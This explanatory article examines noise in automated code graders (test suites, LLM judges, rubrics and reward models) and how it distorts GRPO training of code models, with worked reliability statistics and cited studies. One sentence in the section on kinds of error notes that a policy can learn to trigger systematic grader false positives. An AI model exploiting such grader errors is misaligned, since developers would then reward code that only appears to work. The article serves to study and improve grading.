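# Noise in Automated Code Grading and Its Effect on Training Code Models

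## How does a grader's score become a training signal for a code model?

Automated code grading uses software to score computer programs. Developers of code-writing language models use it because training needs far more scores than human reviewers could supply. The model attempts a programming task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the high-scoring ones.

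The scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the code's quality, and this variation is reviewer noise. For example, a language model acting as reviewer may give a function 8 out of 10 and later give the same function 6. Anyone who trains on these scores needs to know where the noise comes from, what it does to the model, and how to detect it. The answers depend on how a score changes the model.

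### The training loop

The training loop is a form of reinforcement learning, and the model being trained is called the policy. In each round, the policy makes several separate attempts at a task, such as a bug report and the project's code (the repository). Each attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts for one task form a group. For a short exercise, a rollout may be a single function. A coding agent opens files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, so its rollout is the whole record of that work, ending in a patch (a set of edits to the repository).

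A grader then gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The algorithm uses the rewards to adjust the policy's parameters, and the next round begins with the changed policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, dealt with mathematics rather than code and sampled 64 answers to each question.

In the basic loop, the score is the only feedback used to update the policy. Any explanation a reviewer might have written is lost, and the algorithm cannot distinguish a correct reward from a mistaken one.

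### Four kinds of grader

A test suite runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 tasks from real open-source projects, accepts a patch if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do. Running the code gives tests a large advantage over graders that only read it. However, tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, and they can also reject correct code. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI audit of difficult SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that some tests rejected valid solutions because the tests enforced details of one implementation or checked for features the task never mentioned.

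Tests also don't measure maintainability, the ease with which another programmer can read and change the code later. A test compares outputs, so a clear three-line function and forty lines of copied code with meaningless variable names both get a reward of 1 if their outputs are correct.

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review AI-written patches as they would any contribution. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some rejections were for poor code quality, but others were because the patch did not fix the problem or broke something else, so the rejection rate does not measure maintainability alone. The patches came from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and unlike human contributors,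 the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

The tests also miss other qualities, such as security. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites a benchmark of web back ends on which security exploits succeeded against about half of each model's functionally correct programs.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to review code. In its simplest form, it reads the task and the patch and returns a single score. It can detect bad names, duplicated logic and needless complexity. But it does not run any code, and as Gerek and colleagues point out, a judge that receives only the issue text and the changed lines cannot inspect the rest of the repository. Such a judge can't check whether the project already has a helper function for the job. A single score also doesn't show why the judge gave it. A 6 might reflect a penalty for a suspected bug, for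 style, or for both.

A judge can instead work through a rubric, a list of criteria that it checks one by one. In the method that Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, developed, an agent first explores the repository and writes yes/no criteria for the task, each with a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (must have). Some concern what the issue asks for and how the code would behave when run. Others concern whether the edits stay small and whether the patch weakens existing tests. The judge then marks each criterion, and the score is

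score = (sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria) / (sum of all the weights)

With three criteria of weights 3, 2 and 1, a patch that satisfies the first and the last scores 4/6, or 0.67.

This gives the judge some information about the project, but it adds a source of error, because the criteria can be wrong as well as the judge's verdicts on them. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. About 54% of the failed criteria identified substantive problems, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case, and 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or at odds with the task. The language model GPT-5 classified the criteria, so the split also depends on a model's judgment. Still, it suggests that a low rubric score on a passing patch contains real information and error in about equal parts.

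The fourth kind of grader is a reward model, which developers train to give scores. SWE-RM (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reads an agent's full record of work and predicts a single word, YES if the task was solved or NO if it wasn't. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, which gives a continuous value between 0 and 1 without running any code. It can therefore separate two rollouts that both fail the tests. However, SWE-RM's training labels came from tests, so a high score predicts that the tests would pass, and there is no reason to expect it to make up for what tests miss about maintainability.

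Developers can also apply a reward model before the agent finishes a task. An agent may take hundreds of steps and get one test result at the end, which makes it hard to tell which steps helped. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric-based reward model to score the intermediate steps.

The graders can be combined. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends running the code wherever a trusted check exists and keeping preference-based scores for secondary goals, where possible counting them only if the code works. This is a sensible default, but the judge still scores the qualities that tests cannot measure.

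### From scores to advantages

A raw reward says little alone. A score of 0.7 is good on a task where most attempts get 0.3 and poor where most get 0.9. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, handles this by comparing each rollout with the others in its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the rollout more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction has a stronger effect. Two other terms in the method limit how far the policy can move in one update and how far it can drift from a reference model. In the version of GRPO that scores only finished answers, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage, so one bad line in a ten-line program is treated the same as the nine good ones.

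Take eight rollouts for one task, with a test suite that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Three pass.

- The group mean is 3/8 = 0.375.
- The standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484.
- Each pass gets (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29.
- Each failure gets (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77.

The standard deviation is calculated with a divisor of eight, the group size, as in the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Code that divides by seven would give advantages of +1.21 and −0.72. Either way, the eight advantages sum to zero, and a wrong grade for one rollout shifts the advantages of the other seven.

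Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If a judge scores every rollout for a task two points too low, the mean also falls by two points and the advantages don't change. Gerek and colleagues warn that raw rubric scores are comparable only between patches graded with the same rubric. This isn't a problem for GRPO if the whole group shares one rubric, because GRPO compares scores only within the group.

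When all eight rollouts get the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. This happens often with pass/fail tests on hard tasks, where no attempt passes. A common remedy is to reward the share of tests passed, so that a program passing six tests of ten scores higher than one passing two. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, found that this produced more signal but did not reliably produce better models, because the extra updates did not consistently push the policy towards programs that pass every test.

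Dividing by the standard deviation erases the size of the gap between scores. If a reward model gives three rollouts 0.71 and the other five 0.70, the advantages are +1.29 and −0.77, the same as if three had passed and five had failed. The division also makes rare results count for more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that the standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers are correct or nearly all are incorrect, which makes the advantages larger. If only one rollout in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. Some variants of GRPO leave the division out.

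Eight rollouts almost never all get the same continuous score, so almost every group produces a full-strength update. How much the score differences reflect the code depends on the score's reliability, which is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the things scored.

### Other uses of a score

GRPO is one of several ways to use a grader's scores. The scores can also be used to build preference pairs, and a training method such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. Another use is to select the best of several samples, which requires no training.

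*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-review tool at Meta that relies heavily on one judge and has been rolled out to more than 5,000 of the company's engineers. One language model reads a code change and lists possible problems. A second model, the judge, scores each listed problem from 0 to 10. A wrong complaint gets 0, a valid but minor one about something like style or readability gets 3 to 7, and a major bug or security concern gets 8 to 10. The tool then filters out complaints using a score threshold and hand-written rules. Although this judge grades review comments rather than programs, the scoring process is the same.

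The judge's scores also helped train the first model. Wong and colleagues sampled several reviews of each code change, paired complaints of the same type, and kept a pair for DPO only if its two scores differed by more than a set amount, which excluded pairs the judge could barely separate. About 5,000 code changes yielded 8,400 pairs. When they tested the judge on 200 reviews, half with a thumbs-up from developers and half with a thumbs-down, it agreed with the developers 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The thumbs are noisy too, so this figure may understate the judge's accuracy. Training on the pairs still improved the first model slightly.

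A grader used to pick the best of several samples only needs to get the top choice right. Raghavendra and colleagues drew 16 patches per task from one model and let different graders choose. Choosing at random solved 39.6% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, choosing by rubric score solved 54.2%, and a perfect choice would have solved 65.6%. A grader that selects well may still work poorly in training, where the score of every rollout in the group affects the model's update. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that gave almost identical gains in selection (4.7 and 4.5 percentage points). Training went smoothly with the first but became unstable and collapsed with the second. The second was worse at separating solved from unsolved attempts across the whole range of scores, and its scores were less accurate estimates of the probability that an attempt was correct.

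### Kinds of error

Suppose the task is to write a function `largest(xs)` that returns the largest number in a list.

A false positive is a wrong program that the grader accepts. For example, suppose a function should return the largest number in a list. The line `return max(xs + [0])` wrongly returns 0 when every number is negative, but it passes any test suite that uses only positive numbers. The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the grader accepts.

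A false negative is a correct program that the grader rejects. For example, suppose a task asks for the largest item in a list and doesn't mention empty lists. The line `return sorted(xs)[-1]` is correct, but the grader will reject it if a hidden test checks for the particular error that Python's `max` raises on an empty list. The false negative rate is the share of correct programs rejected. Subtracting the false positive and false negative rates from one gives J, which is zero when the verdict carries no information about correctness. If a judge returns a number, defining false positives and false negatives requires a cut-off, such as 7 out of 10.

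Whether a grader's score is wrong depends on the designer's aim. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automated graders, Gupta and Joshi (2026) define errors against the reward that the designer intends, and stress that this is already a choice. For example, if a grader passes a patch that works but is unreadable, the result is a true positive if the aim is working code and a false positive if the aim is code that maintainers would merge.

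Errors in either direction can be random or systematic. A random error depends on nothing about the program or task except whether the program is correct. For example, if a judge gives `return max(xs)` an 8 and then a 6 on an identical second reading, a cut-off of 7 means the program is accepted the first time and rejected the second by chance.

A systematic error depends on a property of the code or task, so it recurs when grading is repeated. Wong and colleagues report that a language model warned of a memory leak in the C++ line `buffers = new(buffer.data()) EndToEndBuffers`, although this form of `new` builds an object in memory the program already holds and allocates nothing. A judge that always made this mistake would mark down every program that uses the construct, and averaging ten gradings would not help. Systematic false positives that the policy can learn to trigger, called exploitable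 errors, can do far more damage.

Finding any of these errors requires an oracle, which is a check more trusted than the grader. For the example function, the oracle could be `all(largest(xs) == max(xs) for xs in many_lists)`, run over thousands of lists that include negative numbers. For maintainability, the closest thing to an oracle is expert review, but experts are noisy too. METR gave maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, without saying who wrote them, and the maintainers accepted 68%.

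## How is noise in a score separated from real differences between programs?

An LLM judge gives one patch a 7 and another a 6. The gap may come from the code, from a mistake the judge makes whenever it reads one of the patches, or from chance on that reading. Two scores alone can't show which. Psychologists met the same problem with exams and human examiners, and they dealt with it by treating each score as a sum:

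observed score = true quality + fixed error + run error

True quality is the score the program should get, given the designer's aim. The fixed error is the amount by which the grader is consistently wrong about this program, and the run error changes each time the program is graded.

Suppose a patch deserves an 8, but the judge always deducts two points for a memory leak that isn't there. If run error adds or subtracts about a point, four gradings might give 7, 5, 6 and 6, which average 6.

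If the three parts are unrelated to one another, their variances add, which gives a formula for reliability:

reliability = quality variance / (quality variance + fixed-error variance + run variance)

Grading the same programs again exposes only the run error. Separating fixed error from quality requires an oracle. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly consistent but wrong. Reliability figures based only on regrading count fixed errors as quality, so "repeat consistency" is a better name for them.

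### Estimating the parts

Suppose a judge grades three programs twice each.

| Program | First grading | Second grading | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

- The two gradings of each program differ by 2 points, which is a variance of 2. This estimates the run variance.
- The three means have a variance of 9. However, a mean of two gradings still contains half the run variance, which is 1, so the stable differences between programs have a variance of 8.
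- The stable share is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8.

This share is the intraclass correlation (ICC). Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, gives it in the usual form, where k is the number of gradings per program:

ICC = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

MSW is the average variance within a program, here 2. MSB is k times the variance of the means, here 18. The result is 16/20, again 0.8. The stable variance of 8 includes any fixed errors, which this calculation can't separate from real differences between programs. With only one grading per program, even the run variance can't be estimated. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) says that a single-run design "cannot compute its own noise floor".

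Generalizability theory extends the method to several sources of variance at once. The tester grades every program with several judges and prompt wordings, runs each combination several times, and then estimates the variance from each source and from interactions between sources. For training, a source matters mainly if it affects comparisons inside a group.

| Source | Example | Effect in a group graded by one judge with one prompt |
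|---|---|---|
| Program | One patch handles an edge case that another misses | This is the signal |
| Judge | One judge gives every patch a point less | Cancels |
| Judge and program together | One judge misreads a construct in this patch | Remains, however many runs |
| Prompt and program together | One wording leads the judge to penalise this patch for its short comments | Remains, however many runs |
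| Run | The same judge and prompt give this patch an 8, then a 6 | Remains, but shrinks with more runs |

Averaging reduces each source according to how many instances of it the average covers. If J judges grade every program with W wordings and R runs of each combination, then, leaving out more complicated combinations:

error variance = (judge–program variance) / J + (prompt–program variance) / W + (run variance) / (J × W × R)

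More runs shrink only the last term. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used a fuller version of this formula to plan a safety evaluation with three judges and 141 model responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety score, judges' disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%, and run noise for less than 0.5%. Those percentages describe an average over all 141 responses, in which most of the run noise has cancelled. Run noise can still matter in training, because GRPO uses the scores of single rollouts, and the same analysis found that run noise is large for a single response.

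The judge row in the table holds only if one judge grades the whole group. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) recommends rotating judges across a model's answers so that the harsh and lenient ones balance out in the benchmark average. This works for a benchmark, but it would do harm in a GRPO group, because a rollout graded by a harsh judge would score below the others for that reason alone.

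### What the agreement coefficients measure

Papers on automated graders summarise agreement with several coefficients, and a number that is reassuring for one use can be bad news for another.

The ICC is the share of variation that lies between groups rather than within them, so its meaning depends on what the tester groups. In the example above, each group was made up of repeated gradings of one program, so a high ICC was good. Xin instead applied it to the errors that rule-based checkers of maths answers make within a GRPO group. Gupta and Joshi report the result as 0.53 across eight rollouts. Here a high value means that the checker tends to be wrong about several rollouts of the same task together. Some tasks are harder to check, which may explain part of this.

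Cohen's kappa applies to two graders who sort programs into categories such as accept and reject. It measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each accept 90 of 100 patches and agree on 88. Two judges who each accepted 90% at random would agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. If each judge accepted half the patches and they still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Raw agreement is 88% in both cases, but chance accounts for more of it in the first because both judges accept nearly every patch.

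Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of graders, copes with missing scores and can treat a one-point disagreement as less serious than a five-point one. It compares the disagreement about each program with the disagreement expected if the scores were shuffled among the programs:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

When disagreement is measured as squared distance, the six scores in the first table have an observed disagreement of 4 and an expected disagreement of 16.8. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/16.8 = 0.76, close to the ICC.

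A high value on any of these coefficients is compatible with graders that all make the same mistake.

### Benchmark reliability and within-group reliability

Reliability also depends on how much the programs differ, which matters a great deal for training. Ignoring fixed errors, suppose a judge's run noise has a variance of 1 on a ten-point scale.

A benchmark designer tests the judge on programs from many tasks and authors, ranging from broken drafts to polished code. The programs' true quality has a variance of 4 and the judge's noise has a variance of 1, so reliability is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, which most people would accept.

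The same judge then grades eight rollouts for one task. One policy wrote all eight, so they are similar, and their true quality has a variance of only 0.25 (a standard deviation of half a point). Within-group reliability is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so 80% of the variance in the scores is noise, even though the judge's noise variance is still 1.

If quality and noise both follow a bell curve, the judge orders two random programs from the benchmark correctly about 85% of the time. For two rollouts from the same group, the figure is about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GRPO rescales the scores in each group, so the update is still full-strength, and noise also makes up 80% of the variance in the advantages.

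Reliability coefficients fall when the answers being graded are alike, an effect statisticians call range restriction. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows how large it can be for KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed. On a real set of short science answers, KR-20 was 0.52 both for the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 and for a set of verdicts with no errors. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, read a reliability of 0.7 as 70% true quality differences and 30% measurement error, and treat low values as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu objects that their figure also changes with the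 spread of the samples. A fixed pass mark such as 0.7 is therefore unsafe, since a good judge can miss it when the samples are alike and a poor judge can reach it when they vary widely.

The *CyclicJudge* data allow a rough check of the worked example against real scores. Five models each answered 80 general conversation questions ten times, and the same five models scored every answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B's answers, the variance was 1.530 between questions, 0.266 between answers to the same question, and 1.486 from leftover noise. A single judge would therefore have a reliability of 0.55 across the whole benchmark and 0.15 among answers to one question. The reliability among answers to one question is 0.17 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.12 for GPT-5.2. For Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Zhu and colleagues estimated the variance between answers to the same question at zero.

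These figures are approximate. The within-question figures may be too low because the leftover noise includes each judge's leniency on particular questions, which would cancel within a group. Treating the average of the five judges as the truth also pushes the figures up, because it counts any bias they share as quality. Still, the figures drop from the benchmark to the single question about as sharply as in the invented example.

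Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores for four candidate answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. The correlation was 0.47 across all the answers but 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Squaring these gives the share of variance the two sets of scores have in common, which falls from 22% to 7%.

The reason is that 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and 81% in the reference scores, lay between prompts. The judge's scores reflected fairly well which prompts tended to get good answers. That doesn't help in choosing among the answers to one prompt, and GRPO discards this information when it subtracts the group mean. When Landesberg used the judge to pick the best of four answers, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have. All five judges in a follow-up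 on 500 prompts showed the same drop, from 0.87 to 0.70 for the best judge and from 0.31 to 0.23 for the worst. Test sets can also hide this problem. Adding a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the serious answers apart.

Most of these candidates came from different models or different instructions, so they probably varied more than the rollouts in a GRPO group do. In a small pilot with answers from a single model, the overall correlation was 0.70, but picking by score achieved only 2.2% of the possible improvement. That result is only suggestive, because the pilot used 24 prompts and another language model supplied the reference scores. Landesberg ran no training and did not test code. The main judge ran at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from a model's output, so run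 noise is probably a small part of the problem there. Fixed errors and coarse scoring are more likely causes. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs it compared were tied.

### What more runs can and cannot fix

Grading each program several times and averaging the scores reduces run noise. With k independent gradings, the run variance falls to 1/k. In the group with a quality variance of 0.25 and a run variance of 1, four gradings give a reliability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. Sixteen give 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, the same as a single grading on the benchmark, but a group of eight rollouts then takes 128 calls to the judge instead of 8. Reaching 0.9 would take 36 gradings per rollout.

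Now add a fixed error with a variance of 0.25, as large as the real differences in quality. Averaging leaves it untouched.

| Gradings averaged | Reliability without fixed error | Reliability with fixed error | Repeat consistency with fixed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Reliability never rises above 0.5, however many times the programs are graded. Regrading can measure only the consistency in the last column, which climbs towards 1 as gradings are added. At sixteen gradings, a developer would see a consistency of 0.89 even though error still makes up more than half of the variance in the grader's scores.

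Averaging repeated marks can make LLM judges more consistent without removing their bias, as Sunkavalli (2026) found for essay marking in *LLM Judges as Raters*. Twelve judges marked 2,377 Portuguese and English essays at least three times each, except for one judge that became unavailable before the English part. Sunkavalli fixed the analysis plan before collecting the data. Averaging two runs was enough to bring repeat consistency to 0.80. But on three of the four English essay sets, the averaged marks agreed less well with a trained human marker than a second trained human did, and they also fell short of human accuracy on the Portuguese essays.

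The judges differed in overall severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, but that part of the bias would cancel in GRPO. Sunkavalli also tried correcting the judges against essays with human marks. This removed the differences in severity, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays, and that kind of error does not cancel within a group.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much repeated runs can reduce the variance of a model's benchmark score on code. Sixteen models attempted 99 recent LeetCode problems five times under each of two prompts, writing a new program each time, and LeetCode's own tests decided whether each program passed. Unlimited runs would cut the variance by a factor of 1.34 for the median model, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. The confidence interval would narrow by 14% for the median model and by 23% at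 most. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, which rerunning can't change. These results don't show how much an LLM judge gains from grading the same program again.

The LeetCode data also bear on training, because GRPO learns from the differences between a model's attempts at one problem, which are noise when measuring the model. Zhou and colleagues found little variation of this kind. The median ICC was 0.74, so only about a quarter of the variance in pass/fail results came from differences between attempts at the same problem, and on 80% of problems a model's five attempts all passed or all failed. They used a low temperature of 0.3, and a higher one would produce more varied attempts. Even so, the result supports the assumption that rollouts for one coding task differ much less than programs in general.

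### Averaging over different judges

If one judge's fixed errors set the limit, a panel should raise it, provided its judges make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi's survey mentions a finding from Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) that nine judges carry about two effective votes. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and their majority answer counted as correct.

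The calculation uses r, the average correlation between two judges' errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, r is 0 and the panel counts as nine independent judges. Kohli measured r = 0.39, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges can't raise this above 1/r, about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel was wrong on 9.1% of the pairs on which all nine judges agreed. On two similar datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than the panel.

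Changing the prompt or the temperature made almost no difference to the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, found a similar number, with 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 votes. Its panel did beat every individual judge, and mixing model families helped more than in Kohli's study. The error correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between judges of different families, compared with 0.44 and 0.39 for Kohli's judges.

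Neither study looked at code, and Kohli warns that the correlation may differ for code review. As an illustration, suppose equally good code judges had fixed errors correlated at 0.39 when grading the earlier group, which has a quality variance of 0.25, a fixed-error variance of 0.25 and a run variance of 1. Nine gradings by one judge give a reliability of 0.41. One grading from each of nine judges costs about the same and gives 0.53, because averaging across judges reduces fixed error as well as run noise. Unlimited judges would raise the maximum reliability from 0.5 to only 0.72, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share.

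## How often does a grader change its score on the same code?

Run error, the part of a score that changes when the same code is graded again, differs greatly between graders. Narrow yes/no checks give the same answer almost every time. For one judge that works through many steps, though, run error made up about half the variance in scores.

### Why a language model's score changes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one. At temperature 1, the software picks at random according to these probabilities. Lower temperatures shift the choice towards more likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

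Suppose a judge is about to write its score for a patch, with probabilities of 0.55 for a 7, 0.40 for a 6 and 0.05 for an 8. Two gradings at temperature 1 would match 47% of the time (0.55² + 0.40² + 0.05²), while at temperature 0 the score would always be 7.

However, temperature 0 hides the judge's uncertainty about the patch. The average of many gradings at temperature 1 would approach 6.65, which reflects that uncertainty, but at temperature 0 the average stays at 7 no matter how many gradings it includes. Temperature 0 makes the judge more consistent partly by turning run error into fixed error.

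Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output either. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the judge picks, and the rest of its text then continues from a different token.

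The longer a judge reasons, the more chances there are for a token to flip. If one token in 10,000 flips, a judge that writes 2,000 tokens before its score will diverge in about 18% of gradings, although many of those divergences will affect only the wording. A reward model such as SWE-RM has no reasoning to diverge, because its score comes directly from the probabilities of YES and NO. Its score might still move from 0.7000 to 0.7001, and even that change produces a full-strength update in GRPO if the rest of the group is tied.

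A multi-step judge searches the repository, opens files or runs code before it gives a score. The result of each step influences the next, so two runs on the same code can base their scores on different evidence. In the earlier `largest(xs)` task, for example, the judge might open a test file containing lists of negative numbers and find that the program fails on them. In another run, it might open the documentation instead and never check negative numbers.

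### Why a test result changes

Test suites can also give different results for the same code. A flaky test is one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. For example:

`assert list({"apple", "pear"}) == ["apple", "pear"]`

Some flaky tests depend on the order of items in a Python set. Python doesn't guarantee that order, and for strings it can change each time the program starts. Other flaky tests depend on the clock, the network or which of two parallel tasks finishes first.

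Small failure rates add up, because a patch usually has to pass every test. If each of 100 tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, the suite rejects a correct patch 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5% of the time.

Resource limits have a similar effect. A program that runs close to the time limit may pass in one run and fail in the next. Tests usually run inside a container (an isolated software environment), which may fail to start, run out of memory or fail to download a package. If the training system records any of these failures as a reward of 0, a correct program gets the same reward as a wrong one.

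Most of these faults produce false negatives. False positives can occur when the program itself behaves unpredictably, for example when two parallel tasks sometimes overwrite each other's data. Repeating failed tests until they pass makes this worse, because a program that fails half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. It is safer to retry only when the container or server failed, and to keep the result when the tests ran.

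### Judges that score the whole change

*Measuring Determinism in Large Language Models for Software Code Review* (Klishevich, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, early 2025) tested how consistent four leading models of the time were at temperature 0. Each model read 70 Java commits (recorded sets of code changes) and answered five questions about each, including how long the code would take to write and how maintainable it was. The researchers asked every question five times, clearing the model's context each time, and correlated the answers across runs.

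For maintainability, the correlation between runs was 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.00 for Llama 3.2 90B. GPT-4o's correlation was higher for writing time, at 0.85, possibly because the time estimates ranged from 1 to 89 hours while the maintainability ratings had only five levels. If most commits received one of the middle ratings, small changes between runs would lower the correlation a lot.

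Klishevich and colleagues compared these results with a reliability of 0.52 for human experts rating maintainability and suggested that models may be about as reliable as people. The comparison is weak because the human figure measures agreement between different experts, while the model figures measure each model's agreement with itself. The models are also old now. The study's lasting result is that temperature 0 did not make code reviews repeatable.

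A later experiment compared simple judges with a multi-step one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, built AXIOMBench, 1,962 programs designed to range in quality from production-ready to useless. Three judges, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each program in one part of the benchmark five times on a scale from 0 to 5.

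| Judge | Method | ICC | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | Follows set evaluation steps in one model call | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| CodeJudge | Lists faults, then scores the program from the list | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| CodeVisionary | Gathers information with up to 20 tool calls, then several judges discuss the code | 0.52 | 0.52 |

CodeVisionary's ICC was 38.9% lower than ICE-Score's. Wang and colleagues attribute this to randomness accumulating over CodeVisionary's many steps. That is plausible, but each judge kept its original prompts and settings, so the judges differed in more than the number of steps. The repeat experiment used only one model.

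### Why benchmark averages stayed stable

Individual scores changed between runs, but each judge's overall agreement with human-checked scores hardly did. Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the judge's scores and the human-checked scores for each of the five runs. Its standard deviation across runs was 0.024 for ICE-Score and 0.017 for CodeVisionary, even though CodeVisionary's individual scores were less consistent.

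This happens because run errors mostly cancel over a large set of programs. If the run error on one program is typically one point, the error in the average over 400 programs is about 1/√400, or 0.05 points. The score of a single rollout in GRPO is not averaged this way, so it keeps its full run error.

A stable correlation can still be too low, since noise reduces it by about the same amount in every run. The usual correction is to divide the correlation by the square root of the repeat consistency:

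- For ICE-Score, 0.40 / √0.85 ≈ 0.43.
- For CodeVisionary, 0.34 / √0.52 ≈ 0.48.

This suggests that CodeVisionary might be the more accurate of the two if a developer averaged enough gradings. The estimate is rough, because the correction assumes that errors in different runs are unrelated to one another and to the program's quality, and it was designed for ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations. Some support comes from a test with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.1, where CodeVisionary ranked programs better than ICE-Score even with a single grading (0.49 against 0.40, leaving out programs paired with the wrong task). A noisy judge's scores may therefore contain useful information that a more consistent judge's scores lack.

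The ICCs would also be lower in a GRPO group, where the programs are more alike than on AXIOMBench. The table below shows how the ICCs would fall if the noise stayed the same and the stable differences between programs shrank. The last column uses the same reduction as the earlier worked example.

| Judge | ICC on AXIOMBench | With a quarter of the stable variance | With a sixteenth of the stable variance |
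|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| CodeJudge | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.06 |

### How much an agent's path varies

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that multi-step reviewers take different paths at temperature 0. The study used 465 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. Four review agents checked each one for problems with security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent made fixes. The study measured how many tokens this took but not whether the agents' verdicts changed, so its figures show variation in the amount of work, not in scores.

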